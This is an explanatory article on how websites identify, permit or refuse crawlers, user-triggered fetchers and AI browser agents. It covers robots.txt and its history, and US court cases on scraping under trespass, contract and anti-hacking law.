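# Authorization norms for AI agents on the open web

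## Automated visitors and the ways a website can refuse them

Authorization norms for AI agents on the open web are the laws and customs that govern which automated programs may visit a website and what they may do there. The open web is the part of the internet that anyone with a browser can reach without prior arrangement. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Older kinds of automated programs also visit websites, and according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026), non-human traffic makes up more than half of all internet traffic. Cloudflare sells websites the tools for sorting that traffic, so it is well placed to observe it but also has a commercial interest in the subject.

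A website's owner may welcome some of these programs and not others, or welcome a program for only one purpose. An external boundary is a limit on an agent that comes from someone other than its user or developer, usually the site it visits. It is still unclear whether AI agents will respect external boundaries, and whether those boundaries will be set by site owners, the companies that build agents, the firms that carry traffic between the two, or courts and legislatures.

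### What one request contains

To open a page, a program sends a request to a server, the computer that holds the site, and the server sends back a response. The Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) governs this exchange. Its standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), gives an example request of four short lines: the file's name, the requesting program's name, the site's name and the reader's preferred languages. The server returns the code 200, for success, and the text of the file. No step requires a person. The standard calls any software that starts a request a "user agent", a term that covers browsers, web-crawling robots, household appliances and light bulbs. The request does not have to state a purpose, so a server can answer it without information about how the page will be used.

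The site's operator can still learn something from a visitor's IP address, user-agent string and cookies. The site sends its response to the IP address, so a visitor cannot simply invent one, though it can route its traffic through somebody else's. The visiting software names itself in the user-agent string, which can be false. Fielding and colleagues discourage developers from using another product's name, but HTTP includes no check for this.

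A cookie is a short piece of text that a server gives to a browser and the browser sends back with later requests. HTTP does not itself link one request to the next. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, shows how a server can use a cookie to do this by issuing a session identifier, such as 31d4d96e407aad42, and recognising it when the browser sends it back. A shop can then connect a request for the checkout page with the customer who logged in a minute earlier. But the cookie identifies the session, not who or what is operating the browser, so it stays the same if a program takes over from the customer partway through.

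Real requests are messier than the standard's example. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison set up a page that recorded every request and told ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI tool that operates a browser, to visit it. Willison (2025) reports in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent* that the user-agent string was that of ordinary Chrome on a Mac, while another line in the same request gave the operating system as Linux. The reliable clue was a cryptographic signature under the name chatgpt.com. In a signed request like this one, the signature proves which operator sent the request. Just over a minute later the crawler for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched the same page, because a setting on Willison's site had alerted search engines to it. Its user-agent string contained "bingbot" and a link to an explanation, and a Microsoft tool confirmed that the IP address was genuine.

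Both programs were declared agents, meaning automated visitors that truthfully identify themselves and their operators, but a site owner who checked only user-agent strings would have detected just one. That October, Willison (2025) found that OpenAI's Atlas browser sent the same user-agent string as the latest Chrome on a Mac.

### Three kinds of automated visitor

Suppose a shop has a web page that describes a running shoe and offers it for sale.

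The first program to visit the shoe page is probably a crawler, which fetches many pages on its operator's schedule, for a search index or for training data. It finds the page through a link and copies it without any user having asked about the shoe. Google states that its common crawlers, such as Googlebot, always respect robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not fetch. OpenAI runs one crawler for its search index, OAI-SearchBot, and another for training data, GPTBot, so the shop can ask to appear in ChatGPT's search results and to stay out of the training of OpenAI's models. AI training accounted for 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025.

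Some days later a runner asks ChatGPT whether the shoe comes in a wide fitting. A user-triggered fetcher, a program that fetches a page because a person has just asked an assistant something, collects the shoe page, and the assistant summarises it in the chat. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, and Google says its own fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules". Both companies give the same reason: a user asked for the page. On this view a fetcher is like an ordinary browser, which does not check robots.txt when its owner clicks a link. The comparison is weaker from the shop's side, because the runner reads a summary and may never see the page, with its other shoes and its advertisements.

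Then the runner tells an assistant to buy the shoe. A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for a person, clicking, filling in forms, logging in and buying things. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an agent that can work in the customer's own copy of Chrome or in a remote browser. In the customer's Chrome, it can use every site where the customer is already signed in and, with permission, sign in to others with saved passwords. In the remote browser, it has to stop and wait for the customer when a site requires a login.

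A local agent sends its requests to the shop's website from the customer's computer, with the customer's cookies. Agents that run on Google's infrastructure can be much easier for the shop to recognise, because Google gives them the declared name Google-Agent and publishes the IP addresses they use.

In practice the categories overlap. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, describes the scheme that Cloudflare adopted in July 2026 to sort programs by what they do. Search and Training are separate classes, but the Agent class includes both chat fetchers and browser agents because each acts for a person who is often waiting. A shop that uses the Agent setting to stop chat fetchers from summarizing its pages may therefore also block browser agents trying to make a purchase. Cloudflare also lists a Transact class for checkouts, but it is not among the three simple settings offered to every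 customer. Cloudflare counts Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot as both Search and Training, so a shop that blocks one of them to keep its pages out of a model also loses the search listing. Lee and Becker want operators to split these crawlers up.

### Four ways to refuse

The mildest refusal is a preference signal, a machine-readable statement by a site's owner of what the site permits. The best-known form is robots.txt. Its standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that these "are not a form of access authorization". If a crawler ignores them, the server still delivers the page. Because the file is public, listing a private page there also reveals its location. Koster and colleagues tell owners who need real control to use authentication instead.

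A preference signal can set separate rules for individual visitors, but it depends on their cooperation. The owner addresses each rule to a crawler by name, and the crawler looks up its own name and applies what it finds. A program that never opens the file, or that uses another program's name, avoids the rules meant for it. These signals can also express few kinds of rules. Robots.txt deals with which pages a crawler may fetch. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel site that would let an assistant check seat availability but not pay for a booking without a human's approval, and finds no standard way to express this.

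A website's owner can easily state a refusal of automated visitors in a contract. The owner writes terms of service, in as much detail as a lawyer can devise, and the visitor accepts them, most clearly by ticking a box when opening an account. Breaking the terms does not immediately block the visitor. The owner must first discover the breach and identify who committed it, and can then close the account or sue. Contracts therefore work best against identifiable visitors with accounts, and worst against crawlers that read public pages without ever ticking a box to accept the terms.

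A contract binds people and companies, not software, so if an agent ticks the box accepting a website's terms, somebody will later have to argue about whose agreement that was. Google has partly addressed this problem by designing Gemini so that it may hand the task back to the customer to accept terms of service, create an account or complete a payment. Google lists this as a safeguard but does not guarantee that it will happen every time.

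A technical barrier is a measure that stops a visitor, such as a password, a block on certain addresses, or a challenge meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The site's owner sets it up or, more often, pays a specialist to do it. If a visitor disregards the barrier, the server withholds the page and returns the code 401, which asks for credentials, or 403, which refuses access. This is the only one of the four ways to refuse that works without the visitor's cooperation or a court. It can also work at large scale. More than a fifth of web domains use Cloudflare, and Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would by default block Training and Agent visitors, but not Search, from pages with advertisements on newly registered sites. They take an advertisement as evidence that the owner wanted a person to see the page.

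How well a barrier can separate kinds of visitors depends on the clues in their requests. Agents that declare themselves are easy to sort, but others are harder to identify. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a tool that reports when AI assistants log in or sign up, and says that assistants the tool does not recognise "appear as ordinary traffic". Blocking a category of agents therefore affects honest operators first, which gives them a reason not to declare their agents. Marro and colleagues also observe that owners who cannot tell useful agents from harmful ones often refuse all automated visitors, including tools that help disabled people use the web. They add that a firewall only enforces restrictions and does not show developers of well-behaved agents what the owner would have allowed.

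The last way is statute, which applies even to visitors who never agreed to anything. In the United States the main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which penalises accessing a computer without authorization. A violator risks a lawsuit and, in serious cases, prosecution. These penalties are more severe than losing an account, but enforcement is slow and requires an identifiable defendant. The CFAA does not distinguish between crawlers, fetchers and browser agents, or even between programs and people. It also leaves open whether a line in robots.txt or a clause in the terms of service is enough to withhold authorization, or whether that takes a password. Copyright statutes concern the copying and use of a page more than entry to the site.

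### Identity, permission and responsibility

At least three parties have a say in the purchase of the shoe, and they may disagree. The customer wants the agent to buy it. The shop may want customers to visit the site themselves so that they see its other shoes. The agent's developer has rules about which tasks the agent will refuse and which steps need confirmation. A browser agent can be described as the customer's tool or as another company's service, and both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. When the customer permits what the shop forbids, much depends on which description one applies. If the agent is the customer's tool, the shop has little more say over it than over the customer's choice of browser. If it is another company's service, logging in with the customer's password, the customer may have no right to give it access.

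It is easy to confuse who a visitor is with what it may do and who is answerable for it. Security engineers call the first question authentication and the second authorization. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, splits the first question in two for agents. A service has to authenticate the software, and it also has to authenticate the user and establish what that user delegated.

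A valid signature from chatgpt.com shows that OpenAI's agent sent the request, but not whether the shop allows agents to buy. A correct password shows that the account may buy, but either a person or a program could have entered it. South objects to agents that act indistinguishably from their users because, if an order is wrong, the shop's records point to a customer who may never have seen it. South proposes explicit delegation, in which the agent proves what its user has allowed it to do and remains distinguishable from the user. Cloudflare offers shops a partial version. For assistants it recognises, it shows which one logged in and for which account, so the shop can act against one account without blocking everyone else who uses that assistant.

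Google tells customers that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. This divides the risk between Google and the customer, but it does not bind the shop, which did not agree to those terms and might prefer to pursue Google. Often, more than two parties could be responsible. Lee and Becker point out that one platform may run automated programs for thousands of operators, so a shop that trusts the platform may know nothing about the operator behind a particular visit. They propose that each request include the operator's name. An agent can also pass part of its task to a second agent, and South finds no clear mechanism for narrowing the user's permission as it passes from one agent to the next.

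## 1993 to 2022: robots.txt, a request that crawlers chose to follow

### Overloaded servers and a mailing list

The first web crawler, in 1993, counted web servers. Other crawlers soon began following links from site to site to build search indexes, which put a heavy load on the small machines of the time. Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer who ran the web server of the British company Nexor, tested how much load it could take. He reported in *Robots in the Web* (1995) that twenty simultaneous requests made it extremely slow within minutes. In the week he wrote the article, a crawler (then usually called a "robot") crashed the server with 170 requests in a row.

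Robots also fetched the same files repeatedly, got stuck in endless script-generated pages, and triggered scripts that took actions, such as casting a vote. Koster first tried to address these problems with *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (1993), which asked programmers to name the robot in its user-agent string, give an email address, stay at the keyboard while it ran, and fetch one page a minute or, better, one every five. It also asked them not to bypass barriers that a site had put up. Koster was "ready to strangle" someone who had done this to him to prove how hard it is to limit access on the web.

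On 25 February 1994 Koster sent a proposal to www-talk, the main mailing list for the web's developers. Koster (1994), in *Important*, asked readers not to argue about whether robots were good or bad, since they would "never go away". He proposed that a site's owner put a text file at a fixed address, which robots would read before anything else. This required no changes to servers, browsers or HTTP. Koster called it "a partial solution" and noted that the major robot writers were in favour. Members of a second mailing list, for people interested in robots, settled the details by 30 June and shortened the file's name from RobotsNotWanted.txt to robots.txt. Three days later Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, reported that most robots in operation already used the file or would soon.

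The people who wrote crawlers also largely wrote the rules they were expected to follow. The agreed text, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), describes robots.txt as something that most robot authors "offer the WWW community" and says that nobody enforces it.

### How a crawler reads the file

The 1994 format had only two kinds of line. User-agent named a robot, and Disallow gave the beginning of the addresses it should not visit. Koster drafted a stricter version, *A Method for Robots Exclusion* (1996), which he described as closer to what he "should" have written in the first place, but it never became an official standard. By 2001 he no longer wanted one. eWeek's *No Bots Allowed!* (2001) reports his view that an informal convention might carry less weight in court, and that this might not be bad for an open internet.

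Crawler developers handled the cases that the protocol left undefined in different ways. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) announced an attempt to end these differences, and in 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the result as RFC 9309. Koster was its first author, and the other three authors worked for Google.

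RFC 9309, by Koster and colleagues, divides a robots.txt file into groups. Each group starts with one or more User-agent lines, followed by Allow and Disallow rules. A crawler looks for groups that carry its own name and merges them if it finds several. If it finds none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, and if that is missing too, no rules apply. The crawler then compares the address it wants with each path in its group, starting from the first character, and follows the rule with the longest matching path. If an Allow and a Disallow rule are equivalent, it should follow the Allow rule. If no rule matches, it may crawl the address.

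Suppose the shoe shop publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /reviews/
Disallow: /basket/

User-agent: FindBot
Disallow: /reviews/
Allow: /reviews/trail-shoe
```

FindBot, an imaginary search crawler, has its own group. PriceBot, another imaginary crawler, uses the group with the asterisk because no group names it.

| Address | FindBot | PriceBot |
|---|---|---|
| /reviews/road-shoe | disallowed | disallowed |
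| /reviews/trail-shoe | allowed | disallowed |
| /basket/add | allowed | disallowed |

For FindBot, the review of the trail shoe matches both a Disallow path of 9 characters and an Allow path of 19, so the longer Allow path wins. The last row is probably the shop's mistake. FindBot's group replaces the general group, so the ban on the basket doesn't apply to FindBot unless the shop repeats that line in FindBot's group. A crawler that fetches /basket/add might well put a shoe in a basket, much like the robots that cast votes in 1994.

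The result also depends on which version of the rules a crawler follows. Sebastian Nagel works for Common Crawl, which crawls the web and publishes what it collects. He notes in *The robots.txt standard* (2022) that under Koster's 1996 draft, a crawler followed the first line that matched. Under that rule, FindBot would have stopped at "Disallow: /reviews/" and skipped the trail shoe.

RFC 9309 also covers cases where a crawler cannot get the file. If the server answers with a code in the 400s, such as 404 for a missing file, the crawler may visit everything. If the code is in the 500s, meaning the server has failed, the crawler must treat the whole site as disallowed. If the failure lasts a long time, for example 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy. Otherwise, it should not use a stored copy for more than 24 hours.

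The rule for the 400s also covers 401 and 403, the codes a server uses to refuse access. Oddly, this means that a server that refuses to provide its robots.txt leaves the entire site open to crawlers under RFC 9309, although the same refusal closed the site under the 1996 draft.

RFC 9309 often uses the word "MUST" to specify how crawlers that choose to follow robots.txt should read the file, but it does not require any crawler to follow it. An earlier draft, Koster (2019), described rules that crawlers "are expected to obey". The final text softens this to "requested to honor" and keeps the draft's statement that the rules are not access authorization.

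### Why the large crawlers complied

In early 1994 there were so few robots that Koster could list all the known ones on a single page. When one caused trouble, a server's owner could usually find out whom to write to, and other robot authors would hear about it. One robot that ran from a machine at Imperial College London in January 1994 gave neither its name nor an address for its operator. Koster published the machine's name as an example of bad practice, and later added, "Has since improved." In 1995 he wrote of "considerable public pressure" on robots to comply.

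Compliance also took little work, since a robot only had to fetch one small file per site and compare addresses with a short list. Koster (1996), in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, attributed much of the quick adoption to this simplicity. For the same reason, he opposed most of the extensions people had suggested by then and thought extras such as preferred visiting hours should at most be optional.

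The file also benefited crawler operators. The example in the 1994 text keeps robots out of an "infinite virtual URL space", where a crawler could fetch worthless pages forever. Nagel points out that site owners still use the file to exclude templates and duplicate pages, which improves search results.

The largest benefit was probably the exchange of indexing for traffic. A search engine put some load on a site by copying its pages, and sent readers in return. A web programming book from O'Reilly explains that many administrators welcomed robots because they saw no other way to be listed by search engines and "attract potential customers". Search engines also had a reason to comply, because if they ignored an owner's small request, the owner could block them entirely. Google similarly writes in its *Robots Refresher* (2025) that most commercial operators follow robots.txt files because they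 are technically helpful "and good for relations with website owners".

All of this comes from people who built crawlers or wrote for those who did, and the reasons for complying appeared together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. They do suggest that compliance should be weakest among crawlers whose operators are unknown, do not need the goodwill of site owners, or send no readers back.

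In 1995, Koster was already worried about robots that ordinary users could run themselves. The Fish Search, an addition to the early browser Mosaic, sent out a robot for its user, and one copy fetched 25 documents in under a minute. Koster argued that developers should not distribute such robots to end users, because there could be far too many of them and a developer could not fix faults in copies people had already installed. He also saw an ethical difference between a search engine's robot, which made its data available to everybody, and a user's robot, which worked for one person. He compared the user's robot to somebody who looks for a book by walking into every shop in the area instead of checking the Yellow Pages. He and others persuaded at least some developers to cancel their releases.

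The early definitions did not quite cover a program that fetches a single page for a user. *The Web Robots FAQ*, on the Web Robots Pages, defines a robot as a program that retrieves a document and then, recursively, all the documents it links to, and it excludes normal browsers. Today's user-triggered fetchers don't have to follow links this way, which helps Google and OpenAI argue that robots.txt does not apply to these fetchers. RFC 9309 gives that argument less support, because it calls crawlers "automated clients" and mentions following links only as something that search engines' crawlers do.

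### What sites asked for, and who ignored it

The first large measurements came from a group at Pennsylvania State University that ran BotSeer, a search engine for robots.txt files, from about 2007 to 2010. In *A Large-Scale Study of Robots.txt* (2007), Sun, Zhuang and Giles visited 7,593 government, newspaper, university and large-company sites five times between December 2005 and October 2006. The share with a robots.txt file rose from 35% to 38.5%. Newspapers used it most, at 46%, and Asian universities least, at 15%. Most of these sites asked crawlers for nothing, so compliance took little effort. Nagel found usable files on about 72% of 10,000 leading domains in 2022, up from 68% in 2016, but these sites were more prominent than those in the earlier sample.

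Many site owners who did use robots.txt made mistakes. Sun and colleagues found 282 files with ambiguous rules, 18 with conflicting ones and 13 with the wrong file name. They were unsure whether an empty Disallow line blocked everything or nothing, although the 1994 text had defined it as blocking nothing. They also noticed a few disallowed links in the results of Google, Yahoo and MSN. They explained that the three engines' crawlers worked from stored copies of robots.txt and missed recent changes, which would make the violations careless more than deliberate.

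In *Determining Bias to Search Engines from Robots.txt*, the same group (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2007) asked whether sites treated crawlers equally. For each file, they counted the directories that a named robot could visit and subtracted the number open to robots that the file did not name. A positive result meant that the site favoured the robot. A robot's overall score was the share of all 2,925 files that favoured it minus the share that disfavoured it. Google's crawler had 877 files in its favour and 25 against, so its score was (877 − 25) / 2,925, or 0.29. Yahoo scored 0.20 and MSN 0.12. These scores correlated strongly with the engines' market shares, and the group feared that popular engines would extend their lead because they could see pages that their rivals could not.

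The disfavoured crawlers included programs that harvested email addresses or copied whole sites. A rule against an email harvester probably had little effect, since its operator did not need a site's goodwill. Some sites also disfavoured MSIECrawler, a part of Internet Explorer that fetched pages a user had bookmarked, along with everything they linked to. So in 2006 some site owners already objected to a program that worked for one of their own readers.

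Researchers at Yahoo disputed the finding of bias. *A Larger Scale Study of Robots.txt*, by Kolay, D'Alberto and colleagues, surveyed about 6 million sites and found no significant preference for any search engine. Yahoo had an interest in the answer, but its sample was far larger and less tilted towards big institutions. Both groups may be partly right, judging by Nagel's figures. Of the roughly 7,600 leading domains he could assess in 2022, the number that completely shut out a crawler was 38 for Googlebot, 78 for crawlers the site did not name, 117 for Common Crawl's own crawler, and 318 for AhrefsBot, which gathers data for search marketing. This order is roughly what one would expect if sites allow indexing in exchange for traffic, though even AhrefsBot was completely shut out by fewer than one site in twenty.

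In 2015 Apple gave its crawler, Applebot, a share of Google's advantage by announcing that it would follow a site's rules for Googlebot if the site had none for Applebot. By Nagel's count, this policy reduces the number of sites closed to Applebot from 75 to 43. The policy does not follow the protocol, under which a crawler without its own group of rules should follow the group marked with an asterisk.

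All of these studies counted what sites requested, which is much easier than finding out whether crawlers obeyed. The evidence that the large search engines obeyed consists mostly of their own statements and incidental observations like the one about stored copies. There is even less evidence for smaller operators. eWeek reported in 2001 that many robots ignored the file, but gave no numbers. BotSeer's operators later set up a decoy site to test how crawlers behaved.

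Web archives are a clearer exception because they refused openly. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps dated copies of web pages, announced in 2017 that it would stop complying with robots.txt. Site owners had been using the file to take historical sites out of search results, and the Archive wanted to preserve the web as it had been. Archive Team, a volunteer group that copies sites, goes further and uses robots.txt to discover more links. Its co-founder Jason Scott objects that the file stops people from copying material that matters beyond the site it came from. An archive sends a site few readers and does not depend on its goodwill as a search engine does, so the exchange gives it little reason to comply. Unlike an email harvester, an archive also has a public purpose.

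Koster might have sympathised, since he told eWeek that some robots could have legitimate reasons to ignore the file, such as searching for copyright infringements. In his view, the file was a way for server administrators to give information to a robot, and "thats where it ends". He thought using it merely to keep robots away from public pages was not "in the spirit of free information exchange". Many site owners clearly wanted robots.txt to do more than he had intended.

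### ACAP, a richer language that search engines did not adopt

Publishers could use robots.txt to ask a search engine not to fetch an article, but they could not use it to set conditions on what the engine did with the article afterwards. In 2006 the World Association of Newspapers, the European Publishers Council and the International Publishers Association proposed the Automated Content Access Protocol, or ACAP. It extended robots.txt so that publishers could express more complex permissions in a form that crawlers could follow without a person interpreting legal terms. The first version was ready in November 2007.

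Like publishers, Narayanan and Warden found the choice between allow and disallow too crude. In *Web Crawlers and Privacy*, they wanted a standard that could reflect people's expectations about public data, for example that nobody should archive it beyond a certain period.

ACAP depended on search engines adopting it, and the major ones declined. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said in March 2008, "At present it does not fit with the way our systems operate". Google, Yahoo and MSN then reaffirmed their commitment to robots.txt and to sitemaps, lists of the pages that site owners want crawlers to visit. Exalead was the only search engine to confirm that it would adopt ACAP, and it later gave up public search. In 2011 the project passed to the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry.

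The technical objection may have been sincere, since Koster had made a similar one against much smaller additions in 1996. But the engines also had little to gain from ACAP, which would have given them more restrictions to follow. The legal scholar Beth Noveck worried that permissions written in legal terms would lead to lawsuits against engines that did not comply. The publishers' one obvious threat was to disallow the engines through robots.txt, but they would have lost their search traffic if they had done so.

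Other additions succeeded without an official standard. Crawl-delay, a line that asks a crawler to wait between requests, appeared in 40 of the files that Sun and colleagues collected in December 2005 and in 140 by the following October. Site owners addressed it mostly to Microsoft's and Yahoo's crawlers, and Google's crawler ignores it. The Sitemap line, which tells a crawler where to find a site's list of pages, works with Google, Bing and Yandex. A 2002 proposal for a Visit-time line, which would have set the hours for crawling, was not adopted.

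A site's owner could write any of these lines into the file, but a line had an effect only if operators programmed their crawlers to read it. The 1994 agreement therefore gave owners a way to refuse crawlers that the large search engines would generally respect, but operators decided which other requests to support. Under RFC 9309, crawlers still "MAY interpret other records" but are not required to.

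## 1999 to 2024: courts apply trespass, contract and anti-hacking law to scrapers

When a crawler ignored robots.txt, the site's owner could try to block it or go to court. The United States had no statute on scraping, the automated copying of information from web pages for reuse elsewhere, so owners sued under older laws. They first succeeded with trespass claims, then relied on contract law and later on the CFAA, an anti-hacking law Congress passed in 1986.

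Many of the rulings concern preliminary injunctions, which are orders a judge makes before trial based on who will probably win. They show how judges reasoned, but few of the disputes reached trial. Most of the rulings come from California, where many large platforms have their headquarters.

### Trespass: how much harm a robot must do

Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. These facts come from *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), a ruling by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California.

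In April 1999 eBay let Bidder's Edge crawl its site for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a licence, but they could not agree on how Bidder's Edge should collect the data. eBay was willing to license only searches made in response to a user's request, as a tool now called a user-triggered fetcher would make, because these would reduce the load on its site and keep the results accurate. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the site and build its own database so that it could answer faster and alert users to changes.

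Bidder's Edge stopped scraping eBay when eBay asked, then resumed in November 1999 after learning that rival services were listing eBay's auctions. eBay sent a letter and blocked 169 IP addresses. Bidder's Edge got around the blocks with rotating proxy servers, which pass on requests and hide where they came from.

Both sides agreed that Bidder's Edge sent about 100,000 requests a day. eBay put this at up to 1.53% of the requests it received, and Bidder's Edge at no more than 1.11%. eBay could not identify any disruption or extra expense. It estimated its damages over ten months at between $45,323 and $61,804 by assigning Bidder's Edge a share of the total cost of running its system.

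eBay's successful claim was trespass to chattels, an old tort for interfering with somebody's movable property without taking it. The owner has to show that the defendant interfered intentionally and without authorization, and that this caused damage. Bidder's Edge argued that nobody can trespass on a public website. Judge Ronald Whyte answered that eBay's servers were private property to which eBay gave the public conditional access. eBay had refused robots in its robots.txt file and had told Bidder's Edge directly to stop. The file therefore had some value in court as a notice, although the personal warnings and the evaded blocks probably counted for more.

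Damage was the harder question. eBay's lawyers compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots sent into a shop every day to check a competitor's prices. Whyte pointed out that these robots would make up less than 2% of customers, and that the other customers would not see them or notice any difference. He granted the injunction anyway because he expected that if Bidder's Edge could continue, other aggregators would start crawling too, and together they might slow or crash the system. Until trial, the injunction barred Bidder's Edge from using any automated program to copy the auction database without written permission, but it could still gather the information by other means.

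For a few years, then, a site's owner could enforce a refusal against a visitor who did almost no damage alone. This reasoning depended on a prediction that many others would do the same, and not every judge agreed. In *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*, another case from 2000, the court did not expect many imitators and found too little harm.

The Supreme Court of California narrowed the trespass theory in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees over 21 months. Intel demanded that he stop and tried to block him, but he switched to other sending computers. The majority held that unwanted electronic contact is a trespass only if it damages the computer or impairs its functioning, or threatens to. It compared Intel's claim to saying that an unpleasant letter had injured the mailbox, because Intel's computers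 had worked as designed and its complaint was about what the messages said.

Intel relied on a passage in the eBay ruling which suggested that any use of another's server was enough for trespass. The Supreme Court of California said this would misstate California law, and read the eBay ruling as resting on the predicted overload. It also refused to count the hours Intel's staff spent blocking Hamidi, because otherwise an owner could create the required injury just by trying to prevent it.

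The underlying disagreement was about whether to treat a server like land, whose owner can sue over a harmless intrusion. The law professor Richard Epstein argued for this on behalf of several industry groups. He expected most owners to leave their servers open because they benefit from visitors, and the rest to negotiate individual licences. Mark Lemley, writing for a group of professors, objected that people would then need advance permission from everyone whose server their messages might pass through. The majority was "highly doubtful" about Epstein's rule. Both predictions apply quite well to agents, which may visit a dozen shops for one purchase and can hardly negotiate with each shop unless the negotiation is automated.

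Since *Hamidi*, a Californian site suing for trespass to chattels has needed evidence of harm to its computers as well as evidence that it refused access. The law firm Severson summarises a later appeal in which the plaintiffs alleged that others had accessed and copied private legal and medical files without authority. This was not trespass to chattels, because the files were intact and their owners could still use them. A scraper that keeps its request rate low therefore faces little risk of liability under this theory, even if the owner has clearly refused access.

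### Contract: terms that visitors click and terms that sites post

In a contract claim, the site owner must show that the visitor agreed to the terms, but not that the visitor harmed the server. Clickwrap terms appear before the visitor can continue, and the visitor presses a button to accept them, which leaves a record of agreement. Browsewrap terms sit behind a link, usually with a statement that anyone who uses the site accepts them, so the visitor may never have seen them.

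Register.com sold domain names, or website addresses. Its agreement with ICANN, which oversees those names, required it to let anyone look up who had registered each one. Verio, which sold web design and related services, ran a robot that looked up new registrants every day to market to them. Register.com attached a notice to each result saying that, by submitting the query, the visitor had agreed not to use the data for mass marketing. Verio pointed out that the notice arrived only after the data.

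In *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected this defence. Judge Pierre Leval compared Verio to a visitor at a roadside fruit stand who sees a sign pricing apples at 50 cents only after biting into one. The visitor may well owe nothing for that first apple, but a visitor who knows the price and returns several times a day cannot use the sign's awkward position as a reason to keep eating for free. Verio sent many queries every day and admitted that it knew the terms, so Leval saw no reason why it should also have to click "I agree" to be bound by them.

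He distinguished an earlier case, *Specht v. Netscape*, in which users had downloaded a program once, from a page where they had to scroll down to find the terms, and nothing showed that they had seen them. Under these two rulings, terms can bind a user who never clicked to accept them, but the site owner has to prove that the user knew about them. That is easy when a robot returns to one site every day and its operator admits having read the notice, but much harder when a crawler visits millions of sites or an agent visits a shop for the first time on a user's behalf.

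Register.com might have lost its contract claim. Its restrictions broke its agreement with ICANN, which let it forbid mass marketing by email but not by telephone or post. The Second Circuit held that Verio could not enforce a promise made to ICANN. Fred Parker, the judge first assigned to write the opinion, changed his mind while drafting it and died before the ruling came out. His two colleagues attached his draft to the ruling. In it, he doubted that Verio and Register.com had formed a contract at all, but he agreed with his colleagues on the trespass claim. They all relied on the prediction that had persuaded Whyte, that other companies would imitate the scraper if the court allowed it to continue.

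RMG Technologies sold software that ticket brokers ran to buy from Ticketmaster in bulk. According to the Central District of California's decision in *Ticketmaster L.L.C. v. RMG Technologies, Inc.* (2007), one broker, Chris Kovach, had placed over 9,500 orders for about 24,000 tickets, and another customer had made more than 600,000 requests in one day. Ticketmaster's terms prohibited commercial use, the use of robots and "other automated device[s]", and more than one request every three seconds to its ticketing pages.

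RMG's president, Cipriano Garibay, said the product was only a browser for buying tickets and needed a person to operate it. He also said he could not tell what an "automated device" was, since every browser automates a great deal. Judge Audrey Collins called this claim specious. She relied on Adam Lieb, a computer consultant, who explained that a person might set up RMG's programs, but the programs then generated several requests a second by themselves. Kovach described more than a hundred "workers" that searched at the same time for tickets matching his instructions and alerted him when they found some.

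A browser agent also waits for a person's instruction and then chooses and sends its own requests, so under Lieb's distinction it would probably count as an automated device, even at the pace of a single shopper. But Collins had other reasons for her ruling. The request rate broke a separate term, and RMG advertised "stealth technology" that hid a customer's IP address so that Ticketmaster could not block it. When the customer is a broker with a hundred workers, all of these reasons apply, and a court does not have to decide which one is sufficient. When one agent buys one ticket, the ban on automation might be the only one that applies.

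Collins also found that RMG itself had probably accepted Ticketmaster's terms by visiting the site, which she inferred it must have done to build and test its product. Ticketmaster posted a notice on its home page, had required account holders to accept its terms since 2003, and had asked for acceptance at every purchase since mid-2006. The parties disagreed about whether the software ran on RMG's computers or its customers'. Collins did not need to settle this, because she held that RMG was probably also liable for its customers' copyright infringements even if the software ran on their computers, as RMG claimed.

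RMG argued that the injunction would put it out of business, but Collins gave little weight to profits lost from probable infringement. The case ended without a trial. In a later filing, Ticketmaster asked for a permanent injunction and said the court had struck out RMG's answer and entered a default against it.

Contract law also decided the best-known scraping dispute, between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs. hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their own workforces, including predictions of who might leave. In April 2022, hiQ won a ruling under the CFAA that let it read public pages, at least provisionally. That November, however, Judge Edward Chen of the Northern District of California ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, which it had accepted and which prohibited scraping. hiQ had also hired contractors who logged in with false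 identities. The companies settled in December with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on its scraping LinkedIn.

Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, did better than hiQ. Meta sued it over data from Facebook and Instagram, arguing that Bright Data had accepted the terms because it held accounts on both. In January 2024 Chen, the same judge, ruled for Bright Data. He read Meta's terms as governing people's use of their accounts, which did not include collecting public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped anything from behind the login. The result differed from hiQ's partly because the terms were worded differently, and a company can rewrite its terms. It is less clear how new wording could bind a visitor who has no account and never accepts it.

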